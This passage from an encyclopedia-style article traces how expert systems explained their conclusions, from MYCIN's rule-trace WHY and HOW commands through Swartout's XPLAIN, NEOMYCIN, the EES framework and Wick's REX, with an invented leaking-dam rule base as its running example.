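# Reconstructive explanation: separate systems that rebuild an understandable argument for an expert system's conclusion

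## Expert systems and explanations read off the rule trace, 1970s to 1983

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions that normally require specialist training, such as which organism is causing an infection or why a dam leaks. In reconstructive explanation, a second program explains a conclusion to the people who must act on it. This program takes the conclusion and some of the evidence and uses its own knowledge of the field to build a supporting argument, which may contain steps that the expert system never took.

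Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, separates the line of reasoning, the steps by which the system reached its conclusion, from the line of explanation, the steps shown to the user. In reconstructive explanation the two can differ a good deal. In the older design, trace-based explanation, the program produces the line of explanation by selecting, trimming or rewording a record of its own reasoning. That design dates from the 1970s, chiefly from the medical program MYCIN, and later designs were meant to fix the problems people had with it in MYCIN.

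### Rules, engine and trace

An expert system of this period had two main parts. The knowledge base held facts and rules about the field, and the rules typically took the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The inference engine was a general procedure for applying the rules to a case, and it contained no knowledge of the field itself. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, notes that designers widely agreed on keeping the two apart. As it ran, the engine could keep an execution trace, a record of the rules it applied, in what order and to what data.

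The following knowledge base about a leaking concrete dam is invented for illustration and is not suitable for inspecting real dams. "Uplift" is the upward pressure of water on the dam's underside, and the "toe" is the dam's downstream foot.

- D1: If the hazard is high uplift, then the action is to clear the drains and lower the reservoir.
- D2: If the dam is concrete, and the leak runs through the concrete, then the hazard is an open joint.
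- D3: If the dam is concrete, and the leak runs under the base, and the drains have clogged, then the hazard is high uplift.
- D4: If the downstream face is dry, and water is rising at the toe, then the leak runs under the base.
- D5: If the foundation has drains, and the flow from them has dropped, and the reservoir level has not dropped, then the drains have clogged.

In one case, also invented, the dam is concrete, its downstream face is dry, and water is rising at the toe. The foundation has drains, the flow from them has dropped, and the reservoir level is steady.

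An engine can work through these rules in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the data and applies any rule whose conditions hold. D4 and D5 apply immediately, their conclusions make D3 apply, and D3 makes D1 apply. Backward chaining starts from the goal. The engine looks for rules that could settle the goal, treats their conditions as new goals, and repeats this until it reaches something only the user can supply, then asks for it. MYCIN used backward chaining, which suits a consultation because the engine asks a question only when a rule needs the answer. If the downstream face had been wet, D4 would have failed, D2 and D3 would have failed with it, and the engine would not have asked about drains.

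Suppose the engine tries rules in numerical order, as MYCIN's did. The trace for the dam then looks like this:

| Step | Current goal | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action | Tries D1, which needs the hazard. |
| 2 | Hazard | Tries D2. Question 1, is the dam concrete? Yes. D2 now needs the path of the leak. |
| 3 | Path of the leak | Tries D4. Question 2, is the downstream face dry? Yes. Question 3, is water rising at the toe? Yes. D4 succeeds: the leak runs under the base. |
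| 4 | Hazard | D2 fails on its second condition. Tries D3, whose first two conditions hold. D3 needs the state of the drains. |
| 5 | State of the drains | Tries D5. Question 4, does the foundation have drains? Yes. Question 5, has their flow dropped? Yes. Question 6, has the reservoir level dropped? No. D5 succeeds: the drains have clogged. |
| 6 | Hazard | D3 succeeds: high uplift. |
| 7 | Action | D1 succeeds: clear the drains and lower the reservoir. |

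MYCIN's rules also had certainty factors, numbers between −1 and +1 that indicate how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. The dam rules omit them.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, built at Stanford, helped physicians choose drugs for patients with meningitis or with bacteria in the blood. According to the project's own retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations began with a RULE command that Edward Shortliffe added for debugging. It printed the rule under consideration in LISP, the programming language. The group then saw that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. Translation took fairly little effort, because the rules drew on a library of only 60 building blocks and each block came with an English template. Randall Davis later turned RULE into a WHY command and added a HOW command.

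Both commands read a structure that Scott, Clancey and colleagues call the history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node is a goal, and it records how the program pursued that goal, by asking the user or by trying rules, and why each failed rule failed. When a rule needs another fact, the goal of finding that fact is placed below the rule.

The WHY command moves up this tree. In a session that Scott and colleagues print, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and the program shows rule 37, separating the conditions already established from those still open. It has established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen. If the infection also did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY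 moves up a level, to rule 3 and the goal of identifying the organism.

MYCIN's HOW command moves down the rule trace. If the user asks how MYCIN reached its conclusion about oxygen, it cites rule 27. If the user asks how it determined that the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user had answered.

The explanations work the same way in the dam example. If the user types WHY at question 6, the program shows D5: the foundation has drains and their flow has dropped, so if the reservoir level has not dropped, the drains have clogged. A second WHY shows D3 and the goal of finding the hazard, and a third shows D1 and the top goal, choosing an action. After the session, the user can ask HOW the program established high uplift, and it shows D3 with its three conditions. Asking HOW it established that the drains were clogged brings up D5, and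 asking the same about the reduced flow brings up the user's own answer to question 5.

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, points out that this takes little extra work. A backward-chaining engine must keep a stack of unfinished goals anyway, and that stack answers "why", while the record of completed deductions answers "how". MYCIN's history tree also kept the rules that failed, although Gilbert complains that such a record omits them, leaving a program unable to explain why it rejected something. A physician could ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus and learn that rule 33 required a round organism, but this one was a rod. In the dam case, the same facility would report that D2, the open-joint rule, failed because the leak runs under the base.

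### What the trace leaves out

Suppose the user of the dam program now asks why clogged drains mean high uplift. No sequence of WHYs and HOWs will answer this. In MYCIN, WHY meant roughly "in which rule does this goal appear, and what does that rule conclude?", and interpreting it the same way here only produces D3 again. The physical reason is that water seeping under the dam pushes up on the base. Drains relieve that pressure. When they clog, the pressure rises and offsets part of the dam's weight, which leaves less friction to stop the dam sliding. The five rules contain none of this, and the program reaches the right conclusion without it.

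Other questions get accurate but useless answers. For example, the program considered an open joint first because 2 comes before 3, and it asked whether the foundation has drains to avoid asking about the flow from drains that don't exist.

William Clancey met these problems when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. He published his analysis in 1983. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* examines one of its examples, rule 535 (the "alcoholic rule"), condition by condition. The rule has five conditions: the infection needing treatment is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, the organism may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2).

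The five premises have different roles, though they look equal on the page. The first three set the context, and their order makes MYCIN determine whether the patient has meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial. Across the rule base, this ordering moves the consultation from the general to the particular: whether there is an infection, what kind it is, whether it is bacterial, and which bacteria are involved. This is a respectable diagnostic strategy, but the program has no means of stating it. The fourth premise saves a pointless question by relying on the social assumption that a minor is not an alcoholic. Only the fifth contains the medical evidence.

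MYCIN did not store the reason even for the fifth, which is that alcoholics tend to breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, carrying *Diplococcus* with them, and have weak defences against infection. Clancey calls this kind of knowledge support. He distinguishes it from strategy, which is the plan that orders the goals, and structure, which is the classifications of diseases and findings that let a plan pick out the relevant rules. In MYCIN, all the strategy and structure was buried in the conditions of rules, and most of the support was absent.

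Someone had chosen the order of the conditions within a rule, but the order of the rules themselves was often arbitrary. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 precedes rule 543, so a student who took that sequence for clinical method would have learned something false.

Rules like these, which work but omit the causes and principles that justify them, are usually called compiled knowledge. Clancey doubts that experts once held the full argument and condensed it, as the term suggests. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave a reason slowly and tentatively. He concluded that the rules were mostly habits of thought that had evolved to handle ordinary cases, and that the expert's own causal model behind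 them might be incomplete, or might never have been learned at all. If so, an interviewer can't always recover the missing argument by asking for the skipped steps.

Clancey considers writing the rules at the causal level from the start, but mostly rejects the idea. Many steps in the course of an infection can't be observed directly. A physician often infers the organism's route into the body from the diagnosis, so the route doesn't help in reaching the diagnosis. A student who worked through every ordinary case from first principles would also be slow. Clancey concludes that the causal support for the diagnostic rules should sit alongside them and partly duplicate them.

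The lack of support for rules limits a system's decisions as well as its teaching. One MYCIN rule bars tetracycline for patients under 8. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that in 1975 he understood every word of this rule but could not see why it was correct. The reason for the rule is that the drug deposits in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, but MYCIN could only apply it.

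Clancey's evidence is an insider's close reading of one rule base, prompted by an attempt to build a tutor, and he did not measure what readers understood from the explanations. Others at the time reported similar gaps. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, mention a rule that pairs carbenicillin with a second antibiotic without explaining that the two drugs reinforce each other against a serious infection. They add that MYCIN could summarise several rules in one answer, but users had to type a number for the level of detail they wanted and seldom did. Gilbert also notes that early trace explanations were repetitive, referred to internal arithmetic, gave minute detail when the user wanted an overview, and took no account of what the user already knew. Better editing can fix some of these defects, but it cannot supply a justification that was never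 in the knowledge base.

### Three readers and two questions

What an explanation needs to provide depends on who is reading it. A knowledge engineer, who writes and repairs the rules, wants to find the faulty one. A domain expert, such as a physician or a dam engineer, wants to check that the profession would accept the rules. The user has a decision to make. MYCIN's developers had all three in mind, but all three had to use the same few commands. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* cites a later survey in which physicians ranked good explanation first among the requirements for a clinical advice program.

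These readers also ask different questions. One is how the system reached its answer, and the other is whether that answer is right. A reply to the second is a justification, an argument that the conclusion is correct, whether or not the system used it.

The engineer needs little more than an answer to the first question, and a trace answers it well. The expert needs answers to both. She can follow the trace to D3, supply the physics of uplift herself, and approve the rule or object to it. The user mostly needs an answer to the second, and the trace gives him one only if he already trusts the rules. Gilbert similarly judges that traces help the engineer who is debugging a knowledge base but are of limited value to the typical user. Southwick proposes a demanding test, which is that the explanation should leave this user able either to act on the conclusion or to refute it. This matters in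 medicine because the physician is morally and legally responsible for the treatment.

Users need both questions answered. Suppose whoever typed in D5 forgot its third condition. When the operators draw the reservoir down for maintenance, less water reaches the drains, their flow drops, and the program reports clogged drains and high uplift at a healthy dam. The trace would show D5 with two conditions, and a dam engineer reading it would probably notice the gap. A clear paragraph on how clogged drains raise uplift would describe the physics correctly without revealing the mistake.

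Justifications can also mislead. Medical students long learned that "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that research had discredited this mechanism, but he still thought the phrase worth teaching as a memory aid. By 1993 he no longer believed that a justification is an objective record of why a rule is correct. He wrote that people can find any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change.

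### Enrich the knowledge base or build a second program

Clancey also describes a small demonstration program that tries to supply the missing reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program removes the context and screening conditions from a rule and restates the rest as a step in a standard account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholic rule, it prints that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient open to infection. MYCIN had used neither step to reach its diagnosis, so the line of explanation contained material from outside the line of reasoning even when the program explained a single rule.

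There were two ways to do this on a larger scale. The first was to enrich the knowledge base, so that each rule is stored with its justification and the strategy is written down where a program can find it. William Swartout's XPLAIN did this by recording the designer's reasons as it generated the expert system. The explanation then stays close to what the system did, but somebody has to supply all that knowledge. Clancey reports that recasting MYCIN's rules in a more explicit form took many hours with their original authors. He also credits the plain rule format with letting the team build and test MYCIN quickly.

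The second way was to leave the working rules alone and have a separate program, with its own knowledge of the field, explain the conclusion. Wick argues that this could free engineers designing the system from worrying about whether end users can follow its method. For the dam, D1 to D5 would stay unchanged, and the second program would receive the verdict of high uplift and a few findings, such as the water at the toe and the reduced flow from the drains. It could then explain the physics that the trace leaves out. But if it doesn't examine D5, it cannot show that D5 has lost a condition.

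## Explanations generated from a richer knowledge base, 1983 to 1991

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, points out that whoever writes an expert system has the reasons for its rules in mind but leaves them out of the code, because the program runs without them. He compares running such a program to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. His remedy is an automatic programmer, a program that writes other programs. It would produce the expert system from stated facts and principles and record its steps, and explanations could take the reasons from that record.

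### The digitalis program

Swartout tested the idea on a program that recommends doses of digitalis, a family of heart drugs. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and patients differ widely in their sensitivity. The original Digitalis Therapy Advisor, from MIT, lowered the dose for patients with conditions that raise sensitivity, such as low potassium or high calcium in the blood. It could also produce explanations by translating its code and execution trace into English.

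These explanations had the same gaps as MYCIN's, and a lot of clutter. To explain how it had checked one patient's thyroid, the program printed that it had added myxedema (a disease of the underactive thyroid) to one bookkeeping list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The explanation included neither a direct statement that the program would lower the dose nor a medical reason for lowering it.

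In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. He did not analyse the transcripts formally, but he noticed three kinds of question. Some users asked how the program calculated a figure. Others asked why an action was sensible. When one asked about a temporary reduction, Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The third kind came from users who were unsure what the program's own questions meant, such as whether kidney function that was abnormal but steady counted as "stable". The old explanation routines could answer only the first kind. XPLAIN could also justify actions, but it did not address confusion over terms.

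### How XPLAIN writes a program

XPLAIN starts with two separate bodies of knowledge. One, the domain model, holds facts, chiefly about causes, but doesn't specify what anyone should do about them. It includes the facts that high calcium, low potassium and a higher level of digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that the model marks as dangerous.

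The domain principles supply the methods. Each is a general procedure with blanks in it, and the one for anticipating drug toxicity has three parts:

- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Domain rationale:** a pattern to look for in the domain model, in which some finding and an increased level of the drug both cause the same dangerous change.
- **Prototype method:** if the finding is present, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it.

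Swartout calls the automatic programmer the Writer. It begins with the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It handles that goal as follows:

1. It finds a principle whose goal matches. If several match, it takes the most specific.
2. It searches the domain model for everything that fits the rationale. In the simplified model that Swartout works through, high calcium and low potassium both fit.
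3. It discards unsuitable matches. The finding can't be the raised drug level itself or a finding it has already matched, and the finding and the drug together must do at least as much harm as the sum of their separate effects.
4. It copies the method once for each match and fills in the blanks. One copy reduces the digitalis dose if calcium is high, and the other does so if potassium is low.
5. It places the copies under the original goal in a tree and treats their steps as new goals. It continues until it reaches built-in operations such as multiplication.

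The finished tree is the refinement structure. The leaves make up the working program, and the branches above them record where each piece came from.

The two copies don't specify what happens when a patient has both high calcium and low potassium. Under another principle, the program runs the checks one after the other, so the second reduction applies to a dose already lowered by the first. Before using this principle, the Writer confirms from the domain model that neither finding causes the other, because the program would otherwise reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. It also confirms that having both findings is worse than having one. It requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a constant below one, since repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one sample case, the patient's calcium is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of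 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

### From the record to an answer

When the program prompts for the patient's calcium level, the physician can type "why?". The explanation routines first state the goal above the current step. They then look up the rationale that produced the step, fill in its blanks with whatever matched, and translate the result into English. Finally, they describe the step itself. If the physician has already asked the same question about potassium, the answer begins, "The system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Increased serum calcium also causes increased automaticity." It ends by stating that the program reduces the dose for high calcium, as it does for low potassium. The routines keep track of what they have already explained, so this answer is shorter than the one about potassium and draws the comparison.

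Clancey's demonstration program also gave causal reasons for MYCIN's rules, but those causes had played no part in MYCIN's diagnosis. The digitalis program doesn't use the causal model while it runs either, but the model determined what the Writer wrote. If someone deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, the new program would contain no calcium check to explain. An XPLAIN justification is therefore still a kind of trace, like MYCIN's explanations, but it records how the program was written instead of how it ran.

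The record also lets XPLAIN describe a method more generally than the code does. A direct translation of the code for anticipating toxicity is a list of nearly identical instructions, one for each finding. XPLAIN can instead translate the principle, and say that the program looks for findings that cause a dangerous change that digitalis also causes, and reduces the dose for each one present. It then lists the findings, which are high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. A physician who reads this explanation learns what makes a finding a sensitivity, and could suggest one that the program lacks.

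Whoever writes a principle can attach a "viewpoint" to any step, marking the audience that should see it, so that physicians aren't shown bookkeeping. Suppose a user asks why the program requests information about a certain rhythm disturbance. With the computer viewpoint switched off, the answer is that digitalis may cause this disturbance and that it is a highly specific sign of toxicity. Switching that viewpoint on produces an answer about setting a value to 1 or 0, which would help whoever maintains the program. The label needs to be attached only once because every copy of the step inherits it.

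Swartout credits the better explanations more to the refinement structure than to the software that wrote the English. The editors who reprinted Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) likewise argued that better explanation depends on a more powerful representation of knowledge, not just on better language facilities.

Writing down the principles also exposed a medical mistake. The old program treated myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium. In the new system, myxedema failed the requirement that the effects add together, so Swartout went back to the medical literature. He found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, which lets the drug build up without making the patient more sensitive to it, so it belonged in the part of the program that models excretion. The old explanation had reported the 0.67 reduction accurately but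 gave no reason for it that anyone could check.

### NEOMYCIN and the explanation of strategy

XPLAIN's principles justify what a program does about a finding. The diagnostic strategy implicit in MYCIN's rules required a different approach, so Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, reorganised and extended MYCIN's knowledge base to give their teaching program access to it.

Clancey and Letsinger wrote NEOMYCIN's strategy as meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other knowledge, and kept them free of medical content. They list separate stores for the structure of the problem space, for rules about causes and about the links between data and hypotheses, and for ordinary facts about the world. MYCIN's assumption that a minor is not an alcoholic would fit among the ordinary facts. NEOMYCIN also covers diseases that a doctor might confuse with meningitis, and its current list of competing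 hypotheses guides which data it collects.

Because the strategy is separate, a program can explain it concretely or abstractly. Hasling, in *Abstract Explanations of Strategy in a Diagnostic Consultation System*, calls an explanation concrete if it refers to the current case and abstract if it gives a general principle that also applies to other cases. In an invented example, the dam program from the previous section could explain concretely that it asks whether the downstream face is dry in order to tell a leak under the base from a leak through the concrete. It could explain abstractly that, when two hypotheses remain, it looks for a finding that fits only one of them. MYCIN's method could produce neither kind of explanation, because D4 contains nothing about choosing between hypotheses.

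In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling, Clancey and Rennels recommend abstract explanations for teaching and for explaining by analogy. The commentary printed with *NEOMYCIN* (1981) describes the meta-rules as a generic procedure that makes it easier to build knowledge bases for related problems in other fields. A strategic explanation shows why the program asks a question at a particular point, but it doesn't show that the medical rule behind the question is sound. It can therefore supplement a justification like XPLAIN's but can't replace it.

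### The Explainable Expert Systems framework

In 1985 Neches, Swartout and Moore described the Explainable Expert Systems framework (EES), which extended XPLAIN's method into a general tool for building expert systems. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris writes that EES was meant to provide a wider range of explanations and make maintenance easier.

EES keeps descriptive facts apart from methods, as XPLAIN did. Its domain model arranges concepts from general to specific and records the relations between them. The model also defines the program's terms, which XPLAIN did not do, so users can ask what a word means. EES stores methods as plans, each with a description of the goals it can achieve and a sequence of steps. An automatic program writer derives the working system from the domain model and plans and keeps a design history, the counterpart of XPLAIN's refinement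 structure.

When no plan fits a goal, the program writer can use the domain model to restate the goal in equivalent terms. Paris illustrates this with the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), a prototype that suggests style improvements to Common Lisp programs without trying to work out what the programs are for. One of its suggestions is to replace the function SETQ with SETF. Both store a value, but SETQ works only on a simple variable, while SETF works on any "generalized variable", a storage location that an access function can name.

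A conventional expert system would contain a rule to replace SETQ with SETF and no reason for it. The program writer in EES derives the replacement in these steps:

| Goal | What the program writer does |
|---|---|
| Improve the program's maintainability | Finds a plan for improving any characteristic of a program, and fills in "maintainability". |
| Apply transformations that improve maintainability | Finds no plan. The domain model states that all transformations are either local or distributed, so it splits the goal in two. |
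| Apply local transformations that improve maintainability | Finds no plan. The model defines these as replacements with a more general use than the original, so it restates the goal in those words. |
| Apply local transformations whose replacement has a more general use | Finds no plan for a whole set, so it creates a goal for each transformation in the set. |
| Apply the SETQ-to-SETF transformation | Finds a plan and produces the specific action. |

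PEA can check a local transformation by looking at a single expression, while a distributed transformation involves several places in the user's program. The program writer needs this distinction because PEA searches for the two kinds in different ways.

The useful reason is in the third row, where the model equates easier maintenance with more general use. Paris concedes that some programmers will deny that SETF makes a program easier to maintain. She argues that the rationale matters most in such cases because it shows users why the system made the recommendation. A programmer who disagrees can then object to the definition of easier maintenance, which the rule alone would not have shown.

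### Follow-up questions

XPLAIN could shorten an answer it had partly given before, but it could not detect when the user had misunderstood. In *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, Moore and Swartout (1989) argue that explaining is a dialogue, and they built a planner that uses the user's reactions to decide what comes next.

The planner starts from a goal for the conversation, such as persuading the user to make a change. It searches a library of explanation strategies for one that could achieve the goal. Each strategy has conditions, which can refer to the knowledge base, to a model of what the user knows and wants, or to the conversation so far. The chosen strategy sets smaller goals, which the planner expands in the same way until each is a single act, such as recommending something or stating a fact. The planner saves the whole plan, including its assumptions about the user.

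In Paris's example conversation, the user wants to improve a program's maintainability, PEA recommends the SETF replacement, and the user types "Why?". The planner searches the design history for goals that the replacement serves and finds six, ranging from applying this one transformation to improving the program as a whole. The user evidently shares two of them, improving the program and improving its maintainability. The planner picks maintainability because it is more specific, and PEA replies that the replacement is a transformation that improves maintainability.

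The user types "Why?" again. The EES planner checks its saved plan, interprets the question as being about its last statement, and answers with the definition from the third row of the table. It adds that SETF can assign a value to any generalized variable and SETQ only to a simple one. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability, which the user had requested. The user then asks EES what a generalized variable is, reads the definition, and types "Huh?". The saved plan shows that the planner has just tried a definition, so the planner switches to examples and gives the two parts of a Lisp pair.

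The planner can also anticipate some of these questions. In an example from *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991), the planner defines "generalized variable" without being asked, because the user model shows that this user doesn't know the term. The knowledge base contains many differences between SETQ and SETF, but the explanation includes only the one relevant to maintainability.

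These sample dialogues show that the planner could interpret vague questions sensibly. Paris reports no measurements of whether this helped people understand PEA's advice better.

### What a shared source guarantees

Moore and Paris list fidelity as their first requirement, meaning that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They think this requires generating the text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. Text that a programmer writes in advance can become false when someone changes the program. In XPLAIN and EES, an engineer changes the domain model or a principle and reruns the automatic programmer, which produces a new program and a new record to explain it from.

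The design of EES supports only the claim that a program and its explanation come from the same source, which is narrower than Paris's claim that the explanations are "always guaranteed to be accurate". Even the narrower claim assumes that the automatic program writer and the text generator work correctly, and it covers only code that the program writer produced. XPLAIN let engineers write some parts by hand, and it could explain those parts only by translating the code, as the old digitalis program had done.

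The source itself may be wrong. Suppose an automatic programmer writes the dam rules, using a principle that a finding points to one cause only after the program has ruled out the others. If the domain model records that clogged drains and a falling reservoir both reduce the flow from the drains, D5 will include its third condition, that the reservoir level has not dropped. If the model omits the reservoir, D5 will lack that condition, and the explanation will present clogged drains as the only cause of reduced flow. The explanation would match the program, but both would be wrong. A dam engineer could still spot the missing cause, as she could in a rule trace.

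An explanation from a shared source can also be incomplete. XPLAIN could not explain the tests that the Writer applied before combining two dose reductions. Swartout had considered these tests a matter for programmers, but he came to accept that whether two conditions add to each other's danger is a medical question that physicians should be able to get answered.

### The reader's needs and the cost of rebuilding

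A faithful account of how a program was derived may still be a poor argument to give its users. A derivation is only as clear as the method behind it, so XPLAIN and EES still require engineers to choose a method that end users can follow, a requirement Wick wanted to avoid. If Wick is right, such a derivation best serves the engineers who maintain the principles, since they need to know exactly how each piece of code arose.

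Some of Swartout's own examples also show limits in what XPLAIN could explain. The digitalis program might recommend giving no drug for three hours and then 0.25 mg. At 11 p.m. this would mean waking the patient at 2 a.m., although a few hours make little difference with digitalis. A physician would want to know how much the timing mattered, but XPLAIN couldn't tell her. Swartout also discusses "white lies", the simplified accounts that teachers give before the full one. An early version of the digitalis program cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while a later one varied the cut with the potassium level. He suggests that a system could describe the old method first because it is easier to understand, and then correct it, but he acknowledges that a system that only presents its own reasoning can't do this.

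Dialogue planning in EES answers part of the objection. The planner can start from a goal that the user shares, leave out familiar steps, define a term, and try an example or an analogy when a definition fails. But when it justifies an action, it draws its reasons from the design history and the domain model. If the program reached its answer by a method that no practitioner would use to defend it, the planner can reword or shorten the justification but can't give a different one. PEA's derivation is short and close to how a programmer might argue, so it is a weak test of this problem.

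The other limitation is that the owner of a working system like MYCIN would have to replace it to get explanations this way. Swartout considered a program that would instead analyse finished code and recover the principles behind it. In theory this would make any program explainable, but he saw two obstacles. The analyser would need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN's domain model and principles contain, and it would have to infer which principles lay behind the code when more than one reading might fit. Anyone who had assembled that knowledge could generate a new program fairly easily, so he preferred to start from the principles.

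Swartout first planned to write the development record by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. He changed his mind when he found that most of the difficulty lay in representing the knowledge, which he had to do anyway to produce good explanations. His rebuilt digitalis program was unfinished. It could anticipate and assess toxicity, but it lacked the routines for judging whether the drug was helping and the model of how the body removes it. The systems built with EES, which Paris describes as demonstration-size, included programs for diagnosing faults in computer networks and for helping doctors in cardiac intensive care. Moore and Paris could reuse many explanation strategies from one field to the next, but each new field still needs its own domain knowledge in a form that EES can use.

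The approach still has supporters. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, call a modular design of this kind desirable and recommend planning the explanation facility early, together with the system it will explain. That advice comes too late for developers who already have working rules and only want them explained.

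## REX: a second problem solver that rebuilds the argument, 1988 to 1992

Michael Wick worked on both kinds of explanation. With J. R. Slagle he built Joe, a trace-based program that Southwick describes as an attempt to get as much information as possible from a reasoning trace. Joe answered a reporter's questions: who, what, where, when, why and how. To answer "who" and "when", it recorded the author of each data entry and stamped each value with a time. At the dam, such a program could report which operator had noticed the weaker flow from the drains, and on what day, but like MYCIN, it could not explain why clogged drains raise the pressure under the base.

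Wick's other line of work dropped the assumption that an explanation must come from the trace. In 1988 he, William Thompson and Paris (who also worked on EES) wrote a workshop paper titled *The Line of Reasoning versus the Line of Explanation*. A year later, Wick and Thompson's *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) presented a model of explanation built on that distinction. Like Gilbert, they thought that traces suited a system's engineers better than its end users. In their view, an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. Producing one is then a hard problem in itself, requiring knowledge of the field as well as the line of reasoning. REX is their program for doing this.

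The EES dialogue planner also treated explaining as problem solving, and Wick counts it as part of the same movement. But it took the reasons for an action from the design history and the domain model and worked out how to present them, whereas a reconstructive explainer also has to work out what the reasons are.

### The argument from experts' memory

Wick defends the design partly by pointing to how people explain. He cites the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1984) for the claim that experts can't recall many details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain, an expert combines a partial memory of the work with other things she knows, such as what she read in a textbook.

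A dam engineer might inspect a site in the morning and decide within minutes that uplift is high. That evening the owner asks her why. She remembers wet ground at the toe and a drain that was barely running, but she may not remember what she looked at first or whether she considered an open joint. She fills the gaps with what she knows about seepage and gives the owner an orderly argument that differs from the reasoning she used that morning.

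Wick suggests that this freedom "may be in part responsible" for the high quality of human explanations. The caution is appropriate, because evidence from memory research that experts rebuild their accounts wouldn't show that rebuilding makes the accounts good. Clancey's physicians often could not justify their own rules, which also suggests that experts don't always have the textbook knowledge to draw on.

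An expert system also differs from the engineer in that it can store every step it takes, while she rebuilds because she has forgotten hers. Its designers therefore need another reason to rebuild, so the argument for REX depends mostly on the faults of traces. The comparison with human experts shows that rebuilt explanations are familiar and that people accept them from one another all the time.

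### What goes in and what comes out

A trace-based explainer can use the whole trace, but Wick describes the reconstructive explainer as finding plausible connections between some "observed elements" of the line of reasoning. The expert system supplies its conclusion and a few intermediate points from its reasoning, and the explainer looks for its own way to connect them.

Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, mention two further features of Wick and Thompson's design. The explainer is a complete expert system that could solve the original problem itself, and its explanation may not reflect the first system's reasoning at all. The first feature makes sense because an explainer that receives only a verdict and some findings has to establish that the findings support the verdict. This is much of the original problem, although knowing the answer in advance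 narrows the search.

Wick's 1994 article gives only this outline and refers to Wick and Thompson's 1992 article, *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation*, for a full discussion. The 1994 article doesn't describe how REX stored its textbook knowledge, how it searched for a route and chose among several, how it turned the route into text, or how a designer adjusted the coupling, meaning how closely the explanation had to follow the reasoning. Wick writes that he and Thompson "demonstrated" that the approach can produce improved explanations, and they claim "significant improvements over traditional approaches" in their 1989 abstract. Neither statement comes with a measurement, such as a count of how many users understood the advice better.

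There is also some doubt about what REX's output is supposed to be. The 1992 article defines explanation as taking the operation of an information-processing system as input and generating a description of that operation. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, quote this definition and object that it fits trace-based explanation well but is misleading about reconstructive explanation.

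They seem to be right. A description of what the expert system did is false if it includes a step the system never took, but a step added to an argument for the conclusion only has to be true of the dam. In his 1994 article, Wick borrows names for these two kinds of output from Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson. A decision explanation sets out the steps behind a piece of problem solving, and a world explanation deals with objects and events, such as how the heart works. A rebuilt argument about clogged drains is defensible as a world explanation, but Wick expects reconstruction to supply decision explanations as well.

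### Choosing an argument: the lathe planner

Kühn and Birk took up the approach at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They described in detail how their reconstructive explainer, RIETO, picks one argument out of many. The procedure is their own, so REX may have made this choice differently.

RIETO explains production plans for a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Each planning problem specifies the finished part, the blank it starts from, the available machine and tools, and circumstances such as the lot size and the deadline. The plan is a sequence of clamping and cutting operations. Kühn and Birk show a plan for making a drive shaft from a cylinder in seven cuts, which gives the tool, cutting path and cutting parameters for each cut.

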